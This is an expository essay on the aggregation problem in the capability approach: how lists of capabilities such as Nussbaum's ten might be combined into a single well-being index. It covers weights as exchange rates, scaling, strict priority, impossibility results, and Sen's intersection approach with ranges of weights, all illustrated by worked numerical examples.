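# The aggregation problem in the capability approach: can lists of capabilities become a single index?

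## Capabilities, functionings and the question of a single index

The capability approach is a framework in economics and philosophy for judging how well people live by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Researchers now use it to identify the poor, compare countries and think about health, education and disability.

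The capability approach assesses people's lives on a list of dimensions, such as health and education, that researchers measure separately. This makes it hard to say who lives better when one person is healthier and another is better educated. An index, which is a rule that turns scores in several dimensions into one number, would give an answer. But whoever builds the index has to choose weights, which set how much a gain in one dimension counts against a loss in another, and people disagree about them. The aggregation problem is the question of what to do about this disagreement.

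### The bicycle and the capability set

Writers on the approach usually explain its vocabulary with the example of a bicycle, which people mostly want because it gets them around. Getting around is a functioning, which is something a person actually does or is. Being well nourished and taking part in politics are also functionings. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a voter who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there.

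A person who learned to ride as a child and a person with a disability that rules out cycling get very different amounts of mobility from identical bicycles. Capability scholars call the causes of such gaps conversion factors. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, sorts them into personal factors (physical condition, skill), social factors (whether custom allows women to ride) and environmental factors (whether there are decent roads).

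Suppose the cyclist has a job across town and could walk, cycle or take the bus to get there. Today she takes the bus, and that is her functioning. Her capability set contains all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, including those in which she walks or cycles, and she chooses one of them.

A capability set has to be made up of combinations of functionings, because opportunities that are open one at a time may not be open together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent in a society without decent social provision. She could take a job and feed her family, or stay at home and look after her children properly. A list of her separate opportunities would include both, even though no combination in her capability set does.

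The set of lives open to a person matters, as well as the life they end up with, because two people can end up in the same condition with different options. In *The Standard of Living*, his Tanner Lectures of 1985, Sen compares two people who are starving to the same degree, one because they are too poor to eat and the other because they are fasting for religious reasons. Their nourishment is the same, but only the person who is fasting could have chosen to eat.

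### Why not income or satisfaction?

Income is the obvious alternative, since it is already a single number. Sen objects with an example of two poor people, A and B. A has more money and eats more than B, but also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and so is more undernourished. It would be strange to conclude that A has the higher standard of living.

Whole countries can differ in the same way. Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) compares gross national product per head with life expectancy at birth in 1984. South Africa had $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years, and China $310 and 69. Robeyns also reports a 1997 study by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi, who found in Chilean household survey data that income on its own was not a significant determinant of shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition. Income did play a role, but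 a highly non-linear one that depended on the person, the household and the region. Income therefore matters, but it is a poor proxy for the things people need it for.

Satisfaction, by contrast, fails as a measure because people get used to hardship. Someone who is poor, ill and overworked may have learned to be content, but Sen does not believe this means they are doing well. Measuring desires instead does not help much, because people without hope stop wanting what they cannot have. Sen still counts happiness as one valuable thing among several.

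Market prices supply the weights that turn national product into a single figure, but there is no market price for being literate or for appearing in public without shame. The capability approach therefore gives up a ready-made total. Sen knew this, and asked why anyone should reject "being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong". That is a good reply to defenders of national product, but it leaves open how vague the alternative has to be.

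### An open framework and a list of ten

Sen and Nussbaum use these ideas for different purposes. Sen's framework has no fixed list of capabilities, because he wants the people concerned to choose them through public reasoning. For a particular study, he picks items such as longevity or literacy.

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, thinks that a theory of justice has to commit itself. She asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and answers with ten central capabilities:

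1. **Life:** reaching the end of a life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health:** good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, safety from violence, and choice in sexual and reproductive matters.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using one's mind, with the education and the freedom of expression that this takes.
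5. **Emotions:** loving, grieving and forming attachments, without fear stunting them.
6. **Practical reason:** working out one's own idea of a good life and planning by it.
7. **Affiliation:** living with and for other people, and having a standing equal to theirs.
8. **Other species:** living in some relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. **Play:** laughter, games and recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment:** a say in politics and, on the material side, property and work on equal terms with others.

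Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities serves as a minimum standard of justice. A decent political order must bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each one. She leaves open what justice demands above that threshold. She also declines to offer any overall assessment of the quality of life in a society, even for comparing countries. In her view, the ten capabilities differ in quality as well as quantity, and nobody can reduce them to a single numerical scale without distortion.

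The aggregation problem therefore affects Sen more than Nussbaum. Sen wants to say which lives and societies are doing better overall, so he faces the problem directly. Nussbaum wants to know whether anyone has fallen below the minimum in any of her ten capabilities, which requires ten separate answers but no total.

Choosing which items to list is separate from choosing how to weight them. Robeyns points out that many functionings are trivial and some are evil (in a country that never punishes rapists, some men have the capability to rape), so anyone who lists things worth promoting has already made value judgements. As Sen observes, though, putting an item on the list gives it some positive weight without fixing how much. Two people could therefore accept all ten of Nussbaum's items and still disagree about every difficult comparison between two lives.

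### Three kinds of aggregation

Suppose a city council wants a single figure for how well its residents live. Its analysts would have to aggregate in three different senses of the word:

- **Across the dimensions of one life.** They combine a resident's health, education, mobility and so on into one score for the life she leads, or for any other life she could lead.
- **Across the options in one person's capability set.** They combine the scores of all the lives open to her into one value for the set.
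- **Across people.** They combine the residents' values into one figure for the city.

Aggregation across people raises questions of fairness. Simple addition is one method, but critics of utilitarianism have long complained that it ignores who gets what. A city where half the residents thrive and half suffer can have the same total as one where everybody does tolerably well. Adding up capabilities also raises a problem of its own. Robeyns, following the economist Kaushik Basu, describes a family that can afford higher education for only one child. A teenager in that family has the capability to go only if no older sibling has gone already. Assessing each child separately and adding up the results would count the same opportunity several times.

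There is a technical literature on aggregating the options in a set, and two simple methods recur in it. One values the set by its best option, as economists routinely do with the bundles of goods a shopper can afford. Sen notes that this implies a person loses nothing if every option except the best disappears. Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, makes the same complaint about standard methods of evaluation, which are based only on the outcome a person selects, and sees a compelling case for also considering the number and character of the alternatives she turned down. The best-option method rates the person who fasts and the person who starves equally if we suppose that the faster would rank fasting first and that both lives get the same score.

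The other method counts the options. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare someone who has ten ways of walking to work with someone who has one way of walking and one of cycling. Counting favours the first person by ten to two, although the second plausibly has the more meaningful choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of a tenth brand of washing powder, which would add as much to the count as the option to vote in a democratic election. Counting can also miss an improvement. When a government eradicates malaria from a region, the people there have no more options than before, because they can no longer "choose" to live in a malarial area, yet they are plainly freer to live well.

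Fayard and colleagues propose a compromise. They first discard any option that is no better than another in any dimension and worse in at least one (going to work on one leg adds nothing if you can walk). They then apply an adjustable curve to the values of the remaining options. Depending on the curve's shape, the best options dominate the total or the lesser ones have more influence, and someone still has to choose that shape. Sen instead suggests writing the choice into the description of the functioning, so that "fasting" means going hungry when one could have eaten. This mostly moves the problem, because we then have to decide how much having chosen one's hunger counts against being well fed, which is a question of how to weigh the dimensions of a single life.

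The dispute between Sen, Nussbaum and the builders of indices is mainly about the first kind of aggregation, across the dimensions of one life. The other two kinds depend on the first, though they would be hard even if everyone agreed on how to score a life. For example, valuing a set by its best option requires knowing which option is best. Fayard and colleagues assume a function that gives every possible life a value, and they concede that this is a strong requirement, because it may not always be possible to compare all the options.

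### Complete and partial orderings

An ordering is a consistent ranking, meaning that if life A ranks above life B, and B above C, then A ranks above C. In a complete ordering, any two options are either tied or ranked one above the other. A partial ordering is also consistent but may leave some pairs unranked.

Suppose three lives have the following scores out of ten for health and education: A has 7 and 5, B has 6 and 5, and C has 5 and 8. One life dominates another if it has more in some dimension and no less in any other. A dominates B because A is healthier and no less educated, so anyone who values both health and education must rank A above B. But A has more health than C and less education, so dominance does not rank A against C.

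That A and C are unranked does not mean they are equal. If they were tied, raising A's education from 5 to 6 would break the tie in A's favour. Under dominance they remain unranked, since C still has more education and A still has more health.

Sen thinks dominance is worth having. It can rank the living conditions of the very rich above those of the very poor, for example, or register progress when a society improves on all fronts. It also runs out fast, as his own comparison of China and India in the early 1980s illustrates. The Chinese lived to 67 on average and the Indians to 55. More than two thirds of the Chinese could read, against about a third of the Indians. But China had also been through a major famine in 1959–61, and its citizens lacked access to various sources of news. With those items on the list, neither country dominates the other. (The single number was no refuge here.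 Sen worked backwards from the World Bank's growth rates and found that they put India's product per head 54 per cent above China's in 1960, which he called nonsense.)

An index always produces a complete ordering, because any two numbers are equal or one is larger than the other. If we add up the scores for the imaginary lives, C comes first with 13, then A with 12 and B with 11. If we count health double, A comes first with 19, then C with 18 and B with 17. A stays above B both times, as dominance requires. A and C swap places only because the weights changed, since the lives and their measurements are the same.

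The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that aggregation need not mean adding up. Other capabilities are worth very little to someone with no food, so the value of more schooling may depend on how much there is to eat. A weight can therefore change with the scores. Setting the weights still requires a value judgement, but a more complicated one. Sen calls the problem of relative weighting "inescapably evaluational". John Rawls faced a version of it with his index of "primary goods", such as liberties and income.

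Suppose everyone agrees on the list, and researchers have measured each person's score on every item. Can anyone combine those scores into one number that ranks all lives if people haven't agreed on how much each item counts?

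## Why every complete index contains weights

Someone can always combine a list of capabilities into a single index, but the formula will already specify how much each capability counts. Three new lives, for example, might have scores out of 100 for health, education and affiliation in Nussbaum's sense.

| Life | Health | Education | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 60 |
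| C | 50 | 35 | 45 |

A and B both dominate C, so the hard comparison is between A and B. A has 30 more points of health, while B has 30 more points of education and 10 more of affiliation. A plain average of the three scores puts B ahead, by 63.3 to 60. With weights of 0.5 on health, 0.3 on education and 0.2 on affiliation, A is ahead by 67 to 63.

### Weights as rates of exchange

Under the unequal weights, a point of health adds 0.5 to the total and a point of education adds 0.3. Someone who loses a point of health therefore needs 1.67 points of education to restore the same total. The ratio of two weights is the rate of exchange between their dimensions. Only these ratios matter, since doubling all three weights would double every total and leave the ranking unchanged.

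Many formulas have no visible weights but still contain rates of exchange if they meet two conditions. The index must rise whenever one score rises and the others stay the same, as dominance requires. It must also be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the scores never makes it jump.

Raising education in life A from 40 to 41 would raise the index. Because the index is continuous, a small enough loss of health can accompany that gain and still leave the index above its value for A. With the same loss of health but education still at 40, the index is below its value for A. As education rises from 40 to 41, the index must therefore pass through its value for A, and it does so only once because it rises the whole way. The increase in education at that point exactly compensates for the lost health.

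The same argument works starting from any other life. (If education is already at the top of its scale, we can take some away and ask how much health makes up for it.) The rate at which education makes up for lost health may vary from life to life, and nobody needs to have chosen it. For a smooth index, this rate is the slope of the index in health divided by its slope in education, as Munda and Nardo (2005) derive in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*.

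An assessor can also use rates of exchange to find the weights for a sum. Suppose the assessor judges that 6 points of health are worth the same as 10 points of education or 15 points of affiliation. Since the weights have to add up to one, they must be 0.5 for health, 0.3 for education and 0.2 for affiliation. For weighted sums, Munda and Nardo consider this the only method that leaves no doubt about what the weights mean, though they admit that it is laborious and that it fails when the scores are uncertain.

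Index builders more often ask how important each dimension is. In 2003 the OECD recommended giving greater weight to the more significant components of an index. This confuses a component's importance with the rate at which it trades off against other components, which depends on the units used. Suppose a sustainability index lets €100 million of national product make up for a fall of one percentage point in protected species. In a country of a million people, that is €100 per head. An analyst who switches from national product to product per head must therefore cut the ratio of the two weights from 100 million to 100, even though the importance of wildlife has not changed.

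### One formula for many indices

Most indices of well-being in use belong to one family. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, write it as a weighted mean of order β:

I = (w₁s₁^β + w₂s₂^β + … + wₘsₘ^β)^(1/β)

Here m is the number of dimensions, and s₁ is the score in dimension 1 after the analyst converts the raw measurement to a suitable scale. The weights w₁ to wₘ are zero or positive and add up to one. β controls how easily a high score can make up for a low one. The formula would divide by zero at β = 0, so the index uses a product instead: s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₘ^wₘ.

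The rate of exchange follows by differentiation. The slope of the index in dimension 1 is I^(1−β) × w₁ × s₁^(β−1) × s₁′, where s₁′ is the speed at which the scaled score rises with the raw measurement. The slope in dimension 2 has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels I^(1−β) and leaves the amount of dimension 2 that makes up for a small loss in dimension 1, per unit lost:

(w₁ / w₂) × (s₁′ / s₂′) × (s₂ / s₁)^(1−β)

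So the rate depends on the weights, the scaling and how uneven the scores already are. The table shows the three best-known members of the family, with equal weights and no rescaling of the scores.

| Index | β | A | B | C | Education that makes up for one lost point of health in A | The same in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (a weighted sum) | 1 | 60 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 42.9 | about 0.44 | about 1.17 |
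| Minimum | towards −∞ | 40 | 60 | 35 | 0 | no amount is enough |

At β = 1 the last factor in the rate drops out, and a point of health is worth the same to everyone. At β = 0 a point of health is worth less to A, who has plenty of health and little education, than to B. As β falls further, the index depends more and more on the lowest score, and in the limit on that score alone.

The choice of β alone can decide the ranking. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A ranks higher under the sum, but B ranks higher under the geometric mean, by 62.8 to 62.7. With equal weights and β = 2, which favours lives with uneven achievements, A ranks higher by 63.8 to 63.5. Decancq and Lugo doubt that one β should cover every pair of dimensions, because they see no reason to think that education can replace health exactly as easily as income can.

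Rankings based on real data can be just as sensitive to the weights w₁ to wₘ. Decancq and Lugo cite Becker and colleagues, who in 1987 compared 329 American metropolitan areas on criteria such as climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights, 134 of the areas could rank first and 150 could rank last, with 59 areas in both groups.

### Attempts to do without weights

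Many index builders would rather not decide how much education a given amount of health is worth. Decancq and Lugo sort the ways of setting weights into three classes. Data-driven methods compute weights from the distribution of scores. Normative methods use only value judgements, which may be the analyst's, a panel of experts' or those implicit in prices. Hybrid methods combine data with what people say they value or with what is associated with their satisfaction. Data-driven methods and equal weights are attractive because nobody seems to be imposing an opinion.

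Equal weights are by far the most common choice. Mayer and Jencks, who studied ten kinds of hardship in 1989, defended them because they had no reliable basis for anything else. But using equal weights is still a judgment that a point of health is worth exactly as much as a point of education, and Decancq and Lugo conclude that agnosticism about weights is impossible. The judgment may be a good one. When Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers to weight the three components of the United Nations' Human Development Index, the average answer did not differ significantly from equal weights.

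Equal weights also depend on how the analyst divides the list. Suppose the analyst splits health into physical and mental health, and A scores 90 on both while B scores 60 on both. With four equally weighted items, A beats B by 67.5 to 62.5. Neither life has changed, but health now has half the total weight instead of a third.

**Statistical weights** are supposed to deal with this sort of double counting. The usual technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the indicators that captures as much of the variation among people as possible, and the analyst adopts its weights. Suppose health and education tend to rise together in a population, while affiliation is unrelated to either. If the indicators have equal spread, the technique gives health and education equal weight and affiliation none. A and B would then tie at 65, and the index would no longer reflect loneliness.

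Giving more weight to dimensions that are correlated is the wrong way round, because the case for measuring several dimensions is strongest when they do not move together. The weights also shift whenever the data do, even if nobody's values have changed. Schokkaert makes the basic objection in *The capabilities approach* that correlations between dimensions contain no information about what matters. Another data-driven method gives more weight to the deprivations that fewer people suffer. It sensibly gives little weight to going without caviar for breakfast, but it also gives an illness less weight as more people catch it.

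**Weights that favour each person** address a different worry, that people will resent a verdict based on someone else's values. This method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives everyone the weights that maximise their own score. Without limits, it puts all the weight on a person's best dimension, so A scores 90 and B scores 70. To prevent this, analysts set a minimum for each weight. A beats B by 72 to 66 when the minimum is 0.2, but B beats A by 64 to 63 when it is 0.3. The analyst's judgement therefore still affects the ranking, but through the choice of minimum, where fewer readers will look for it. Decancq and Lugo add that what a person does best at may have been the easiest thing to achieve, not what they value most.

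An index that uses **the worst score alone** has no explicit weights, but it still makes trade-offs between dimensions. It gives a low value to societies that neglect something important. The argument about continuous indices does not strictly apply to it, because it ignores improvements in any dimension that is not the worst. Life A, at (90, 40, 50), gets the same value as a life with 40 in everything, although A dominates it. A life with 41 in everything ranks above A, so one point of education outweighs 49 points of health and 9 of affiliation. As Schokkaert remarks, even refusing to make trade-offs is "a well-defined position about these trade-offs".

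The minimum also relies on comparing scores across dimensions. If the examiners had marked education 15 points more generously, A's worst score would be its 50 for affiliation, and the education score would no longer affect the assessment.

**Strict priority** allows no trade-offs between capabilities. Suppose an official ranks lives by health, uses education only to break ties in health, and uses affiliation only to break any ties that remain. A then ranks above B, and B above C. The ordering is complete and respects dominance, but no gain in education can make up for even the smallest loss of health.

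No continuous index can represent such an ordering. A life at (60.01, 40, 60) has slightly more health and much less education than life B, at (60, 70, 60). It ranks above B, and still would with 60.001 or 60.0001 points of health. A continuous index therefore cannot assign (60, 40, 60) a lower value than B. But that life ties with B on health, so education decides the ranking and B must have the higher value.

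Dropping continuity does not help if health can take any value on a continuous scale. At each level of health, the index would need a gap between its values for 40 and 70 points of education, and the gaps for different levels of health could not overlap. There are uncountably many levels of health, but only countably many separate gaps fit on the number line.

If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, an index does exist. It is the sum of the health score multiplied by 10,201, the education score multiplied by 101, and the affiliation score. These multipliers are extreme weights, because a single point of health outweighs the largest possible gains in education and affiliation combined.

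### Scaling is weighting too

A council that has settled on equal weights and a simple average must still decide how to scale the scores. Suppose a doctor argues that a step from 80 to 90 in health is a bigger achievement than a step from 20 to 30, and replaces the health score h with h²/100. The new scale still runs from 0 to 100 and ranks everyone's health in the same order. A's health score falls from 90 to 81, and B's falls from 60 to 36. The equal-weight average now puts A ahead by 57 to 55.3, whereas B was ahead by 63.3 to 60 before the change.

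In Decancq and Lugo's formula, the factor s₁′/s₂′ captures this effect. On the doctor's scale, one more point of health on the old scale is worth 1.8 points of education at A's level and 1.2 at B's. Asking which scale is right does not avoid the problem, because h and h²/100 differ only in how much each step in health is supposed to count.

A more ordinary kind of scaling has the same effect. Analysts often turn a measurement into a score by giving 0 to the bottom of a range and 100 to the top, so a narrower range makes each unit count for more. Carrino (2016), in *Data Versus Survey-based Normalisation in a Multidimensional Analysis of Social Inclusion*, tried two ways of setting the range in an equal-weight index for 63 European regions. The index combined life expectancy, early school leaving, long-term unemployment and poverty. One version used the best and worst values in the data. The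 other used benchmarks from a survey of economics and management academics at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, who said what levels were certainly desirable or certainly harmful.

Life expectancy in the data ran from 77.5 to 84.2 years, and the share of early school leavers from 5.4 to 42.8 per cent. In the data-driven version, one year of life therefore offset about 5.6 percentage points of early school leaving. With the academics' benchmarks of 73 to 83 years and 10 to 20 per cent, it offset one point. Carrino calculated that life expectancy had 55 per cent of the effective weight in the data-driven version and 24 per cent in the benchmark version. Those shares would have been different if he had measured life in months, so the rates of exchange are the safer comparison. Many regions ranked differently in the two versions. The data-driven version also made the economic crisis look milder,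 because it gave less weight to unemployment.

With some formulas, some changes of scale do not affect whether the index rises or falls. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* uses Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons, so the average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255. Expressing the phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that does the same damage, which is ten times as much, makes the average rise from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls either way, because multiplying one pollutant by ten multiplies the index for both years by the same factor.

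The geometric mean is a good choice for quantities, such as those measured in tons, that have a natural zero and an arbitrary unit. Scores for health or affiliation rarely have a natural zero. If an assessor counts only health points above 40, A's geometric mean is 46.4 and B's is 43.8, which reverses the ranking. Ranking by the sum would give the same order after that shift, but the order could change if the unit changed. Welsch reports that when both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, and analysts may change them separately in each dimension, the only continuous index whose ranking never changes is one that ranks by a single dimension alone.

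### When a dimension has only an order

Affiliation may not even have a unit. Perhaps researchers can tell that one person has better relationships than another, but not by how much. Any scores that preserve the ranking would then be equally correct. If health were like this too, h and h²/100 would be equally correct health scores, and there would be no fact about which life has the higher average.

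One could use only the order of the levels and count the dimensions in which each life does better. By that count, B beats A by two to one, but counting can rank the options in a cycle. Welsch imagines three pollutants with levels of (2, 6, 3) in the first year, (4, 4, 4) in the second and (1, 5, 5) in the third. Two of the three pollutants get worse from the first year to the second, and two get worse from the second to the third, yet two are lower in the third year than in the first.

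This is the voting paradox with pollutants in place of voters. Kenneth Arrow proved a more general theorem about combining individual rankings into a social one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out its conditions. Applied to dimensions, they require a method that can handle any set of rankings, ranks one life above another when it is better in every dimension, and compares two lives without regard to any third. Except in the simplest cases, any method that meets these conditions and always gives a complete ordering lets one dimension overrule all the others. A complete ordering without a rate of exchange between dimensions therefore comes close to strict priority.

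Real lists usually mix types of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest that pleasure might have a natural zero and a unit, while preference satisfaction might have only comparable differences and the contemplation of beauty might have only an order. An analyst could throw away information about pleasure or invent some about beauty, but neither option is appealing. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that plausible conditions on combining such scales contradict one another.

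Hedden and Nebel do not accept that overall comparisons are therefore impossible, because they think the theorem relies on an overly restrictive view of how measurement limits aggregation. They may well be right, but their reply is compatible with a very wide range of methods, and they defend none in particular. The rate of exchange still has to come from somewhere other than the measurements.

### Weights for whole capability sets

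All these indices score a single life. Keiding (2018), in *Capabilities and Nontrivial Indices of Health-Related Quality of Life*, considers indices that score whole capability sets. He calls such an index trivial if it values each set by its best option alone, and asks when a nontrivial one is possible.

He begins with four conditions:

- The ranking of sets is complete and continuous.
- Replacing a set in a mixture by an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good.
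- A set is better than any set that lies entirely within its interior.
- For every set, some single combination of functionings in it would be just as good on its own, together with anything lesser.

Keiding proves that, for a sufficiently rich family of sets, an index can satisfy all these conditions only if it is trivial. Such an index uses one fixed list of weights and values each set at the highest weighted sum among its options.

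Anyone who values freedom of choice will object to the last condition, and Keiding himself notes that it may violate the idea of capabilities. Without it, other rankings are possible. He compares a square with two triangles. Each shape represents the combinations of two functionings open to someone. Suppose the square allows up to 1 of each functioning at the same time. One triangle allows up to 1.5 of one functioning or 1 of the other, with a trade-off between them, and the other triangle is its mirror image. Someone might find the triangles equally good and prefer both to the square, because each offers more of something. No trivial index can produce this ranking. To make the triangles tie, it would have to weight the two functionings equally, and then the square would rank higher because its best option would score 2, while the best option in each triangle would score 1.5.

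Keiding shows that, under the three remaining conditions and some further assumptions about the family of sets, every index is an average of trivial indices, each with its own weights, taken over a probability distribution on the possible weights. He interprets this as the position of people who do not yet know what they will come to value. The result depends on the condition about mixtures, which Keiding admits is strong because it introduces the fixed rates of exchange of a weighted sum.

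Suppose a person is equally likely to end up with equal weights or with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only life A is open to her, her set is worth the average of 60 and 67, which is 63.5. If only life B is open, it is worth 63.2. If she can choose between them later, she will pick B under equal weights and A under the others, so the set is worth 65.2. The extra option adds value because she might want it, while a dominated option such as C would add nothing.

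Such an index reflects freedom of choice without counting trivial options such as extra brands of washing powder. Keiding hopes that it will yield an objective ranking of capability sets if society can supply the probabilities. But the ranking now depends on the probabilities, as it previously depended on the weights. Having only B scores higher than having only A, by 63.2 to 62.3, if equal weights are twice as likely as the others, but lower if the odds are even.

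## Ranking lives with ranges of weights

People who disagree about exact weights may still agree on limits. Two panel members might give health 40 and 55 per cent of the total weight, while both reject 10 per cent as too low. In his 1985 Tanner Lectures, Sen suggests working with such limits. An assessor then ranks one life above another only if it ranks higher under every set of weights within the limits, and leaves the remaining pairs unranked.

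### From positive weights to exact ones

Sen begins with the list because listing an item already gives it a positive weight. Positive weights are enough to produce the dominance ordering. Life C, which A and B both dominate, has a lower weighted score than either under any positive weights.

Until someone says more about the weights, dominance is also the only basis for ranking two lives. If nearly all the weight is on health, A scores higher than B, and if nearly all of it is on education, B scores higher. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that, for weighted sums, one life scores higher than another under every possible choice of weights only if it is at least as high in every dimension. They add that dominance also works for dimensions whose levels can only be put in order. Replacing h with h²/100, as the doctor did, would not change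 which life dominates, and researchers could use dominance even if all they know about affiliation is who has more.

Dominance requires that more of each item is always better. Sen admits that an item that is good in some cases and bad in others would cause real difficulty. Paid work might be one, since it helps a person who is bored and harms a person who is exhausted. His remedy is to identify the underlying things that people value for their own sake, such as company or rest. He expects this problem to arise less with functionings than with possessions.

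The next step is to confine the weights to ranges, which Sen says may be quite wide. Narrower ranges let us rank more pairs of lives. Exact weights would let us rank every pair, but Sen considers specifying them overambitious, and he stresses that nobody has to choose between exact weights and none.

Economists call the resulting rule the intersection approach. Let W be the set of admissible weightings, each of which is a list of weights that add up to one. For lives x and y, with scores x₁ to xₘ and y₁ to yₘ:

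x ranks above y if and only if w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ > w₁y₁ + … + wₘyₘ for every weighting (w₁, …, wₘ) in W.

Each weighting in W produces a complete ordering, and the rule keeps only the rankings that all these orderings share. The result is consistent, because if x beats y and y beats z under every weighting, x also beats z under every weighting. Removing weightings from W can add rankings but can never reverse one. A panel can therefore start with wide ranges of weights and narrow them later without withdrawing any earlier ranking.

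### Lives A and B under two sets of limits

Suppose the panel agrees that the weight on health should be between 0.45 and 0.6 and the weight on education between 0.2 and 0.3, with the rest going to affiliation. Infinitely many weightings fit these limits, but the panel only has to check the four corners, where each of these two weights is at the top or bottom of its range. The table also shows the corners for a more cautious panel, which allows 0.3 to 0.6 for health and 0.2 to 0.35 for education.

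| Limits | Health | Education | Affiliation | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 66 | 62 |
| Narrow | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 65 | 63 |
| Narrow | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 72 | 62 |
| Narrow | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 71 | 63 |
| Wide | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 | 62 |
| Wide | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Wide | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 72 | 62 |
| Wide | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 70.5 | 63.5 |

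Under the narrow limits, A leads B at all four corners, by between 2 and 10 points. Any other weighting within the limits is an average of the corner weightings, so A's lead there is the same average of its corner leads and must also be positive. A therefore beats B throughout. Under the wide limits, B leads at two corners and A at the other two, so the pair is unranked. C ranks below both under both sets of limits.

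The wide limits include both equal weights, under which B was ahead, and the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that favoured A. They also let the weight of affiliation, which the panel never discussed, range from 0.05 to 0.5. Anyone who limits some of the weights should check what those limits imply for the others.

*Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) gives the corners for any number of dimensions when every weight has the same minimum and maximum. With three dimensions, a minimum of 0.2 and a maximum of 0.5, the corners are the six ways of assigning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the dimensions. A and B are unranked here too, because education could have the largest weight.

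The corner check also works for the geometric mean, because ranking lives by geometric mean gives the same order as ranking them by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their scores, but the result may differ. Under the narrow limits, B has the higher geometric mean at the second corner, by 62.8 to 60.9, and A does at the third, by 68.0 to 61.9. The panel's members can therefore use their agreement on weights to rank A above B only if they also agree to add the scores up.

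### How often does one life dominate another?

Dominance alone ranks few pairs of people when the list is long and its items are unrelated. Suppose we pick two people at random, and their scores are independent across k dimensions and never tie. Each person is equally likely to be ahead in any one dimension, so the first is ahead in all of them with probability (1/2)^k. The second has the same chance, so one dominates the other with probability 2 × (1/2)^k, or 2^(1−k). This is 25 per cent for three dimensions and about 0.2 per cent for a list of ten such as Nussbaum's.

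Real dimensions are usually correlated, which makes dominance more common. If the healthier of two people is probably also the better educated, for example, the comparisons are not independent. When scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of dominance across k dimensions is 2/(k+1), which is 50 per cent for three dimensions and 18 per cent for ten.

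Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, relate the frequency of such secure rankings to Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation. Tau is the share of pairs that two dimensions rank the same way, minus the share that they rank in opposite ways. With two dimensions and no ties, the share of pairs that can be ranked by dominance is (1 + tau)/2, which is 80 per cent when tau is 0.6.

The Human Development Index combines health, education and income. Using the 2004 data for 177 countries, Foster and colleagues found that no choice of weights could reverse the ranking of 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs, or 69.8 per cent. Among the top ten countries, though, this was true of only 4 pairs out of 45. Australia led Sweden by about 0.006 on the index and was higher on all three components, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. Ireland led Canada by the same margin, but shifting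 0.05 of the weight from education and another 0.05 from income to health reversed the order.

Comparisons over time look more sensitive to the choice of weights. In a 2016 working-paper version of their study, Seth and McGillivray found that more than two thirds of countries' improvements on the index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold under all the weights they allowed. A country's gains over a few years are probably small compared with the gap between a rich country and a poor one, so a decline in one component can more easily cancel them.

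Dominance ranks the most pairs when the dimensions are positively correlated, but that is also when there is least reason to measure several of them. When the items on a list measure different things, most comparisons will depend on the weights.

### Finding the worst off

A government that wants to help the worst off first does not need to rank everybody. In *Disadvantage*, the philosophers Wolff and de-Shalit use this to argue that the aggregation problem is easier than it looks. They say each ministry can look for the worst off in its own area, but the government needs a rough idea of who is worst off overall to divide the budget between ministries.

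They propose consulting the public, experts and disadvantaged people to collect different weightings. Suppose this produces twenty weightings, and the government divides society into fifty groups and ranks them once with each weighting. If the same ten groups almost always appear in the bottom quarter, the government can start with them without settling whether poor health is worse than isolation.

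"Almost always" is a weaker requirement than Sen's. Wolff and de-Shalit compare a city trader who does well at everything except play with an unemployed person who has poor health, insecure housing and few social ties. Someone might give play so much weight that the trader comes out worse off. If that weighting is admissible, the intersection approach leaves the pair unranked. Wolff and de-Shalit would still rank the trader higher, because the trader is better off under the great majority of weightings.

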